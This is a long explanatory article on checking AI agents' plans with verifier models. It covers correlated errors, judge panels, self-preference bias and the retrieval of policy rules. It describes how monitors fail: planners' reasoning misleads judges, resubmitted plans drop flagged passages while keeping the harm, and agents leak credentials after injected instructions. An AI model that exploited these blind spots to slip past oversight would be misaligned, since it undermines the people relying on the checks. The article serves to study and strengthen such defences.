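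Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, AI coding agents made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. When those programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 115.

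The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents made this mistake. Ron and colleagues looked at 158 pairs of imperfect programs from different agents, and in 87 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

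Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times, largely on inputs that the others handled correctly. The worst group of three failed 419 times. If verifiers behave similarly, they will be good at catching a planner's unusual mistakes but poor at catching those that most models make.

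### What language models get wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard where 71 models had each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

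Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since everyone is drawn to a tempting wrong option. The cause hardly matters to an operator. The verifier misses the planner's error only when it reaches the same wrong answer. If it reaches a different wrong answer, it will still object, and the operator will look again.

Kim and colleagues also had some of the models judge other models' work, using their own answers as the key. These judges overrated less accurate models, because they gave credit whenever both had picked the same wrong option. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were incorrect. A verifier weaker than its planner may therefore produce false rejections for the same reason it produces false acceptances.

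More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure designed to allow for accuracy. Such an allowance is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they agree often without having anything in common. Their measure is:

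similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so question difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

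They then asked nine models to mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after a statistical adjustment for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

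The models in both studies are now old, but recent ones show the same tendency, even when their designs differ. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both kinds of model scored essays, chatbot replies and other material against written criteria, with human ratings as the correct answers.

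Three LLMs, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, repeated most of the errors about which a decision model called Jev had been most confident. There were 84 such errors, and 242 of the LLMs' 252 verdicts on the same items matched Jev's wrong answer. That is 96.0%, compared with the 50.3% expected if the models' errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated 94.8% of these Jev errors and 79.8% of the Decider errors.

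The human ratings are an imperfect standard. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, in which case every model lacked the same information. That would be a different cause from shared training. If neither the planner nor the verifier has seen the legal department's memo about preserving materials, both may approve the deletion, regardless of who built them. Giving the verifier the memo might fix this, but switching to another model won't.

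In the same study, overlapping errors limited the benefit of combining models. The researchers simulated a system in which a decision model keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to an LLM. This saved money, but with the cheaper LLMs it never improved on the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. The LLM never checked the decision model's confident mistakes, and it would usually have repeated them anyway.

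Gorbett and colleagues measured the quantity in the formula directly. They had 15 open-weight models judge claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension and the sentiment of film reviews. Before any adjustment, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims, mainly because many models tended to answer yes. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for this tendency, the rate fell to 13.3%.

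They break that 13.3% into 9.3 points that independent errors at the same error rates would have produced and 4.0 points added by correlation. So most of the shared errors occurred because each model was often wrong, not because their errors were correlated. These models answered without reasoning first, and current verifiers on easier material should make fewer errors. When *p*₁ and *p*₂ are small, though, correlation accounts for a larger share of the remaining shared errors. In the example with rates of 10% and 5%, it contributes 1.7 of the 2.2 points.

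### Nine judges, about two votes

An operator who distrusts one verifier might add more and let them vote. Kohli (2026) estimated the value of such a panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided, for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391.

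A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and ρ̄ is their average error correlation:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·ρ̄)

For the nine judges, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ̄, so adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the panel above about 2.6 votes. Two judges count as 1.4 votes. On two further datasets, the nine judges counted as 2.35 and 2.48 votes.

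The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. A simulation predicted that a panel of independent judges with the same ability would be right about 94% of the time. On the two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, because the majority outvoted it when it was right. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers.

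Agreement within the panel was weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. This may be partly because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, so some "errors" are defensible readings. But sorting the items by how much the annotators disagreed explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer sorting.

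A panel of plan verifiers can reject a plan whenever any one of them rejects it, instead of going by majority. A bad plan then gets through only if every verifier misses the problem. Kohli's data suggest that this rule has a limit too, since all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The rule also increases false rejections, because one verifier's mistake is enough to stop a sound plan.

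### Whether to choose a verifier from another developer

Operators often hear that the planner and the verifier should come from different companies. The best evidence for this advice comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They compared how models checked their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from models in other families.

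Their main measure is *verifier gain*, the verifier's precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) minus the solver's accuracy. This is the improvement an operator would eventually get by having the solver retry until the verifier accepts. For plans, it equals the unsafe share minus the residual risk. In the first section's example, the verifier reduced the careless planner's bad plans from 20% to 2.6%, a gain of 17.4 percentage points. In an experiment with 144 solver-verifier pairs, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement from resampling, more accurately with ten attempts than with three.

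For strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek, verification helped most when the verifier checked solutions from another model family, less when it checked solutions from its own family, and hardly at all when a model checked itself. More accurate models accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more closely the text of a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong ones the verifier accepted, even when the two models came from different families. Choosing a verifier from another family is therefore not enough if the two models reason alike.

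One proposed explanation for the weak results of self-checking is that some models already look for errors while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families. The errors that remain would be ones the model tends not to notice, so a second look by the same model would add little.

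Part of the difference in gain, though, comes from how much the solver leaves to improve. The verifier in the first section's example had the same error rates on both planners, but it gained 17.4 points on the careless one and only 1.8 on the careful one. A strong model checking other families checks many solvers weaker than itself, so its average gain would be larger than when it checks its own work, even if it had no bias towards that work. The false-acceptance rates avoid this problem, but they also depend on the solver's strength, since Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect.

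*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, uses a design that can separate these effects. Six models judge every wrong answer that any of them produced, without knowing which model wrote it. The analysis then adjusts for each verifier's general leniency and for how readily all the verifiers accept each model's errors. Any remaining preference is specific to a verifier's own mistakes. An operator could apply the same design to bad plans from several planners.

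The comparison by Gorbett and colleagues is evidence against the advice. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. Errors were less correlated between families than within them (0.26 against 0.36), but the rate of shared errors was almost the same. Pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, and pairs from the same family 9.8%. With a second type of probe, correlation was again lower between families (0.35 against 0.42), but shared errors were slightly more common (8.9% against 8.4%).

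Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so reducing it by a quarter could not prevent many of them. The pairs from different families also included some less accurate models that were the only members of their families in the study. When Gorbett and colleagues left those models out, the reduction was still about one percentage point with one type of probe, but there was none with the other. The one-point reduction was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size.

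The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that models from different families err less alike, but they measure the consequences differently and in different conditions:

| | Lu and colleagues | Gorbett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the models judged | Solutions that another model, or the same one, had written | Fixed claims that none of the models had written |
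| How the researchers read the verdict | From text, after written reasoning | From activations, without reasoning |
| Subject matter | Mathematics, logic puzzles and knowledge questions | Facts, reading comprehension and sentiment |
| Main measure | Improvement over the solver's accuracy | Share of false claims that both models accept |

The first row probably matters most. A verifier can't favour reasoning like its own if it sees no reasoning, so the experiment with fixed claims leaves out the bias that Lu and colleagues describe. Lu and colleagues' set-up is closer to plan checking in this respect. Subject matter may also explain some of the difference. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic, where a verifier can work through the steps, and smaller gains where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Most of the claims Gorbett and colleagues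 used are of the second kind. Many plans involve both, because a verifier can trace whether a backup comes before a deletion but has to know, or be told, which records the company must keep.

"Family" also means different things in these studies. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and treat a model before and after its final training as members of different families, so their results are not strictly about different developers. Kim and colleagues did estimate the effect of a shared developer, holding accuracy constant. Two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often on one leaderboard and 7 points on the other. Those differences are small next to the overall rates of 60% and 42%.

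None of these studies tested verifiers of whole plans, so the size of the benefit for plans is unknown. A model from another developer is still a reasonable choice if it is equally accurate, though the evidence against letting a strong model check its own work is better than the evidence about using a different developer's model. But switching can easily do more harm than good if the new model is less accurate. In the pair with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.36, both models are wrong in 2.9% of cases. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 2.2%. If the replacement has an error rate of 8% instead of 5%, the figure returns to 2.9%.

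Accuracy varies more than that between real verifiers. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports that the small model Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of bad outputs, and warns against assuming that one model family's error pattern applies to another. Among the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29%, but same-family and cross-family pairs differed by less than one percentage point on average. An operator will therefore learn much more from testing a few candidate verifiers on the planner's bad plans than from knowing which company built each verifier.

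## How the planner influences the verdict

A verifier that is good at rejecting one planner's bad plans may be much worse at rejecting another's. Its false-acceptance rate depends on how capable the planner is, whether the planner can argue for its plan, and how often the planner can resubmit after a rejection.

### Stronger planners make less visible mistakes

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning from 12 benchmarks. Stronger models' errors might seem harder to detect simply because those models fail on harder problems, so the researchers compared wrong answers only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

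Nearly every verifier accepted a larger share of wrong answers when stronger models had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models share a developer, which may explain part of the increase, but verifiers from other companies showed the same trend. False rejections changed much less. Most verifiers rejected fewer than 30% of correct answers, and the rate fell towards zero when the strongest models had written them.

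Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never state a final answer. Strong models are more likely to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors and found fewer in the stronger models' work, though this result also relies on one model judging others.

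A plan can fail because its steps conflict or because it starts from a false assumption. A weak planner might delete a folder and then try to copy it. A strong planner might assume that a file's last edit shows when someone last opened it. The rest of its plan follows logically from that assumption, but it deletes a price list that staff read every day and haven't changed for a year.

Difficulty, by contrast, mainly affects whether verifiers recognise correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the verifiers used in AI training, reports that false rejections in data from Zhou and colleagues rose from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% on the hardest. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections on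 hard problems. False acceptances showed no consistent trend with difficulty, except that two reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems.

A better verifier may not make up for the difficulty of catching a stronger planner's errors. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank as the models they were checking got stronger, because both missed more errors. The two reasoning models also missed more errors from stronger models, though the increase appears to have been smaller.

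A verifier tested on a weak planner's errors will therefore look more reliable than it is with a stronger planner. Suppose 20% of a weak planner's plans are bad and the verifier accepts 32% of those bad plans. The operator then switches to a planner with only 5% bad plans, but the verifier accepts 83% of those. Out of every 100 plans, the verifier stopped about 14 of the 20 bad ones before the switch, and stops fewer than one of the five after it. If it also rejects 5% of good plans, the share of accepted plans that are bad falls from 7.8% to 4.4%. The new planner is safer, but the operator would have expected 1.7% from the old test.

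*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, found that code from weaker models was more often wrong even after it had passed its tests. This is compatible with a verifier catching more of a weak planner's errors, because the paper measured the risk that remains after checking, and weaker models submit more wrong code to begin with. In the example, too, the weak planner has the higher residual risk, although the verifier catches more of its errors.

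Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers generally lean towards accepting. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, one LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some models lean towards rejecting instead. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, though the wrong answers in that test were synthetic. GPT-4 leaned heavily towards rejection in the graph-colouring experiment. An operator therefore can't know which way a verifier leans without testing it.

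### Whether the verifier should read the planner's reasons

A planner can also send an argument with its plan. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleGraph, a robot-planning system in which the planner must explain how its plan avoids each harm that the safety rules cover. The system withholds this explanation from the judge, which decides from the steps and the rules, so that "a persuasive justification" can't substitute for a safe plan.

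RuleGraph blocked every harmful plan in tests with 167 instructions. But Taheri and colleagues didn't test a version in which the judge reads the explanation, so it is unclear whether withholding it made a difference. OpenAI's reviewer also doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. A later section describes Anthropic's tests of what its action checker should see.

The most direct evidence comes from question answering. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judge models the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The judges were told to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing out their own reasoning. The false-acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's results on 500 short factual questions, counting "certain" as acceptance.

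| Judge | Qwen3-8B's errors, answer only | Qwen3-8B's errors, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's errors, answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1's errors, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning misled the small judge but helped DeepSeek and Claude catch errors. DeepSeek's reasoning misled all four judges, including DeepSeek itself. When the judges saw only the answers, they accepted fewer of DeepSeek's errors than of Qwen3-8B's. When they also saw the reasoning, they accepted more of DeepSeek's. The comparison is inexact because the two models failed on different questions, but it suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to detect largely because of the accompanying reasoning. The verifiers in the study by Zhou and colleagues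 always saw the reasoning.

A judge seems to accept answers partly because the reasoning reads smoothly. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate for all answers, right and wrong, fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. When the sentences were at the end, it fell only to 39.2%.

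Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer can expose a mistake. In one wrong answer about the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B's reasoning placed the song on the wrong album. A judge that doesn't know who appears in the video might still know the album. After reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning, Claude rejected wrong answers it had previously accepted in 16.6% of the 500 cases, and was misled in only 0.6%. But it also rejected more correct answers, and its false-rejection rate rose from 9% to 44%.

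Seeing the reasoning behind an answer can also help a judge recognise correct work. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o rejected 34% of DeepSeek's correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 2% when it also saw the reasoning. However, it also accepted more of the 22 wrong answers, 16 instead of 5.

Missing reasons probably matter less to a verifier checking a plan than to one checking a bare number, because the plan already shows its steps. The verifier may still need facts that the planner found, such as whether the backup disk is connected. An operator can supply the output of the command that checked the disk and leave out the planner's argument that deletion is safe.

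If the verifier does read the argument, it can treat each reason as a claim to test. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier for expert-level questions can accept, reject or challenge, and is prompted to challenge by default. It challenges the least justified claim and may accept only if every claim is specific and verifiable. If the planner wrote that the originals are safe to delete because step three has copied them, such a verifier could challenge the planner to show that the copy succeeded.

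### When the planner and the verifier are the same model

Models also tend to be lenient with their own work, even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used pass-or-fail criteria that a program could check. They divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failures by its average rate for failures from unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of twelve judges. It was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5.

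GPT-5's verdicts were correct 97% of the time, so the last figure is a ratio of small error rates and is less alarming than it looks. Most of the unrelated models were weaker than GPT-5, so some of the gap may reflect how hard a strong model's errors are for any judge to spot. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as "no commas", only two judges showed a significant preference for their own output. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias there but did not remove it.

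*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, so a high acceptance rate for its own errors isn't proof of favouritism. When the study controlled for the judge's ability, measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76% on MATH-500. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it remained significant for seven of eleven models. Some self-preference therefore seems to be real, but studies without such a control probably overstate it.

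The verdict can also depend on where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the same code or action in two settings. In one, the user presented it in a new conversation. In the other, it appeared in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. Models often rated it as safer or more correct in the second setting. In one test, the second setting made a model five times as likely to approve code written in response to malicious instructions hidden in the project's files.

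The bias also made ratings less useful for telling good code from bad. Working code outscored broken code 99% of the time when the model rated it in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when the model rated it in the same reply that produced it. More reasoning did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to depend on the code's place in the conversation.

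An operator can avoid much of this bias by giving the plan to the verifier in a new conversation. Asking an agent "is this plan safe?" right after writing the plan is a weaker check, even if the same model would do well in a separate session. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated and weak or absent for other authors' work, so Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on a fixed set of examples can make self-checking look more reliable than it is.

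### What happens when a rejected plan comes back

As the first section noted, a verifier with a 10% false-acceptance rate has a 41% chance of accepting at least one of five bad drafts. More generally, if every draft is bad and the verifier accepts each with probability *a*, it rejects all *n* drafts with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one gets through is:

chance that a bad plan runs = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

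If *a* is 10%, the chance is 19% after two attempts and 65% after ten. This assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept each draft and that its verdicts are independent. But verdicts on successive drafts of one plan are probably correlated, because the drafts resemble each other and the verifier has the same blind spots each time.

For a given average false-acceptance rate, a bad plan is less likely to run within several attempts if the verifier's errors on drafts for the same job are correlated. As with repeated checks of a single plan, the chance stays at 10% if the verifier always accepts the same tenth of bad jobs. If it instead accepts each draft with 82% probability on one bad job in ten and 2% probability on the others, the average is still 10%, but the chance of a bad plan running within five attempts is about 19%.

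Useful feedback also lowers the chance that a bad plan eventually runs. If half of all redrafts after a rejection are sound and the verifier accepts every sound plan, a job that starts with a bad draft ends with a bad plan running within five attempts 18% of the time, not 41%. But feedback also shows the planner what the verifier notices, and the planner may remove the passage that drew the objection without removing the danger. If every redraft were still bad and the false-acceptance rate rose by five percentage points with each one, from 10% to 30%, a bad plan would run within five attempts 68% of the time.

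Taheri and colleagues provide a rare measurement on whole plans. They compared RuleGraph with a simpler system in which GPT-4o wrote a plan, judged it and revised it for up to seven rounds. The test used 97 long instructions, most of which mixed legitimate requests with a harmful one. The simpler system's final plan carried out the harm in 14 cases, compared with all 97 when there was no check. However, the system handled only 18 of the instructions correctly. Most of the others ended in incomplete or incorrect plans, or in refusals of the whole instruction.

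Resubmission also changes which jobs are left. Suppose the planner writes a sound plan 95% of the time on 80 easy jobs and never on 20 hard ones, while the verifier accepts 10% of bad plans and rejects 5% of good ones. With independent drafts and no useful feedback, the expected results are:

| Attempt | Plans accepted | Bad plans among them | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74.6 | 2.4 | 3% |
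| Second | 8.5 | 1.8 | 22% |
| Third | 2.2 | 1.6 | 72% |

The verifier is no worse on the third attempt than on the first, but nearly all the easy jobs have passed by then, so most of the remaining plans are bad. An operator who trusts a third-attempt acceptance as much as a first-attempt one would badly underestimate the risk.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect in programming. They drew 200 solutions per problem from each model, used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, and checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of tests. Wrong acceptances became more common as the number of attempts rose, because the problems still unsolved were the hard ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

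The best number of attempts depended on how much harm a mistake did. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with computation free. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. The verifier was a set of tests that never rejected correct code, so the exact limits don't carry over to plans. But more harmful mistakes still call for fewer attempts, so a plan that deletes the only copy of a file should get fewer than one that drafts an email, and should go to a person once those attempts run out.

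## How documents enter the check, and where that fails

A verifier can't enforce a rule it has never seen, even if the planner gets only one attempt. It may have learned in training that companies keep financial records for years, but not that one office's lawyers put a folder on legal hold last Tuesday. A document can supply the missing rule, but finding and applying it takes several steps, and the check can fail at any of them.

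### What a verifier does without the document

A verifier should flag a missing fact, but many models guess instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

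These rates come from factual questions, and nobody has shown that they carry over to verdicts on plans. But they suggest that two equally knowledgeable verifiers could behave very differently when a rule is missing. The output format also matters, because even a cautious model has to guess if the prompt permits only "accept" or "reject".

### A grounded check on the server plan

Suppose the office's document store holds the staff handbook, the IT department's storage policy and the legal department's memos. The planner submits the plan from the first section, in which step three backs up every file that no one has opened for a year and step four deletes the originals.

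The verifier first splits the plan into actions and claims it can check separately. "Delete the originals" is an action. Most of the claims are unstated assumptions, such as that nobody needs a file that has gone unopened for a year, or that the company has no duty to keep it. If the verifier misses one, it won't search for a rule about it, and later steps are unlikely to correct the omission.

It then turns each piece into a search query. As the first section noted, a search for "delete" can miss a memo about "preserving materials". *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval systems, describes searching only once as brittle, because the system can't use what it finds to improve the query. But more searching doesn't always help. *INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) found that letting a model plan its searches without clear direction could bring in irrelevant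 material and make retrieval worse. Premise abduction, in which the model works out what statement would complete the argument and then searches for it, worked more consistently. For the delete step, the missing statement is "no duty to keep these files applies", and a search for duties to keep files has a better chance of finding the memo.

Retrieval can fail even with a good query. The memo may not be in the store because the lawyers sent it by email. The store may hold two editions of the retention policy, and a program that ranks passages by their wording can easily return the old one. Most such programs cut documents into short passages, so a rule and its exception may be in different ones. Retrieving more passages lowers that risk, but Mishra and colleagues note that models often overlook relevant material in the middle of a long input.

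Next, the verifier has to determine which of the retrieved rules applies. One chapter of the handbook might allow staff to delete files unopened for twelve months, while another requires them to keep finance records for seven years. A verifier that is given only the general rule will approve deleting finance records that haven't been opened for a year. Rules can also conflict, as when the storage policy requires staff to clear a nearly full disk and a legal memo requires them to preserve everything on it. The verifier can't resolve this conflict by reading more closely, so someone has to decide in advance which document takes priority.

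Once the right rule is selected, the verifier compares it with the plan. The verifier can't tell from the rule whether "every file unopened for a year" includes finance records, so it also needs facts about the files.

The verdict should name the rule, as in "Reject. Step four may delete finance records that the retention policy protects for seven years." A person can then look up the passage, and the planner can use the verdict to revise the plan. But a correct citation doesn't prove that the verifier reached its verdict by applying the rule.

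Errors at these stages compound. If each of five stages works 95% of the time, and failures are independent, all five work only 77% of the time. The effect of losing a rule depends on the verifier's default. Losing a prohibition leads to a false acceptance if the verifier allows anything the documents don't forbid, while losing a permission leads to a false rejection if the verifier requires a rule that permits the action. An operator may well prefer to require explicit permission for deletions, despite the extra interruptions.

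### Rules and facts

Handbooks and policies mostly contain rules about what people and programs may do. To apply them, the verifier also needs facts about the particular files, people and machines in the plan.

| Rule in the document store | Fact the verifier also needs | Where to find the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Keep finance records for seven years | Which listed files are finance records, and how old they are | File names, contents and dates |
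| Only a file's owner may approve its deletion | Who owns each file, and whether they agreed | Server permissions and staff messages |
| Leave folders under legal hold untouched | Which folders are on hold today | The legal department's current list |
| Delete originals only after a successful backup | Whether the copy in step three succeeded | Nowhere until step three has run |

Searching the handbook more thoroughly won't produce any of these facts. For the first three, the verifier needs access to the server or to up-to-date records. The fourth doesn't exist yet when the verifier reads the plan, so the verifier can only require the planner to add a step that tests the copy and stops the plan if the test fails.

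The distinction also matters for interpreting test results, because an experiment that supplies only rules doesn't measure how well a check could work with both documents and facts. The next section describes agents that had the rules but not the facts, and the section after that describes a deployed checker that receives facts about its surroundings.

### All the rules in one prompt, or a checkable structure

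The simplest design puts the whole policy in the verifier's prompt. No rule can be lost in retrieval, but the verifier has to find the applicable ones itself. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) compared this design with a system that turns the policy into separate, checkable rules.

ShieldAgent turns policy documents into rules before any agent acts. GPT-4o reads the documents and extracts each policy along with its definitions, its scope and a reference to the source. It then rewrites each policy as logical rules made of true-or-false statements, such as "the action deletes data". Further passes split compound rules, make vague ones concrete and merge duplicates, and a person can correct the result. The system then groups the rules by the action they govern.

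When an agent tries to delete something, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules for deletion. It searches the agent's history and uses other tools to decide whether each statement is true. A program then tests the rules.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on records of web agents working in six settings, including an online shop and the software-hosting site GitLab. They created the unsafe records by attacking agents to make them break particular rules. Every method received the same policy. One alternative asked GPT-4o about each rule in turn and rejected the record if any rule seemed broken. Another was GuardAgent, an earlier system that uses one agent to check another. The figures below are averages across two kinds of attack.

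| Method | Accuracy | False rejections | Broken rules it identified | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy in one prompt | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| One question per rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

GPT-4o identified fewer than a third of the broken rules, even with the whole policy in its prompt. Its accuracy and false-rejection rate together imply that it accepted at least a quarter of the unsafe records. So having the policy in the prompt did not ensure that the model applied it. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

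Asking about each rule separately found many more violations but also rejected more safe records, because every question is another chance for a false alarm. With about 29 questions per record, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per question would wrongly reject about 16% of safe records, if the errors were independent. Checking only the rules that apply to the action being checked avoids many of these questions, so there are fewer chances for a false alarm.

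The benchmark favours ShieldAgent in one respect, because the attacks targeted rules that the same researchers had extracted from the documents. The test therefore can't reveal rules lost in extraction. ShieldAgent did somewhat worse on hallucinations, where the agent makes something up, because catching these often requires knowledge that isn't in the policy.

Because some extracted rules may be wrong, ShieldAgent learns a weight for each rule. Its final step allows an action if the estimated loss of safety stays within a limit that the operator sets. This tolerance reduces false rejections, but it could let through an action that breaks a rule with a low weight, so it shouldn't apply to a legal hold.

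### Learning to choose the policy

ShieldAgent looks up rules by action, which works when the action makes it clear which rules apply. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a verifier to choose the policies. The verifier first receives only a short description of each policy's scope. It then requests up to five policies, reads their full text, and labels the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe.

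In one example, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a test database. The agent reads the passwords from a file and emails them to an outside address without asking. RePolicy requests the policy on external messages, finds the clause that forbids sending credentials without the user's confirmation, and labels the behaviour unsafe.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on more than 20,000 synthetic records of agents at work, each paired with the policy that applied. They shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers and added decoys, so the model had to learn from the policies' content. After training on worked examples, the model requested the correct policy about 94.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices and correct verdicts, raised this to 98.5%. Part of that gain may come from requesting more policies, since the average per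 request rose from 1.9 to 3.2 and a request counted as correct if it included the right one. But the model chose decoys less than 1% of the time, so it wasn't requesting policies at random.

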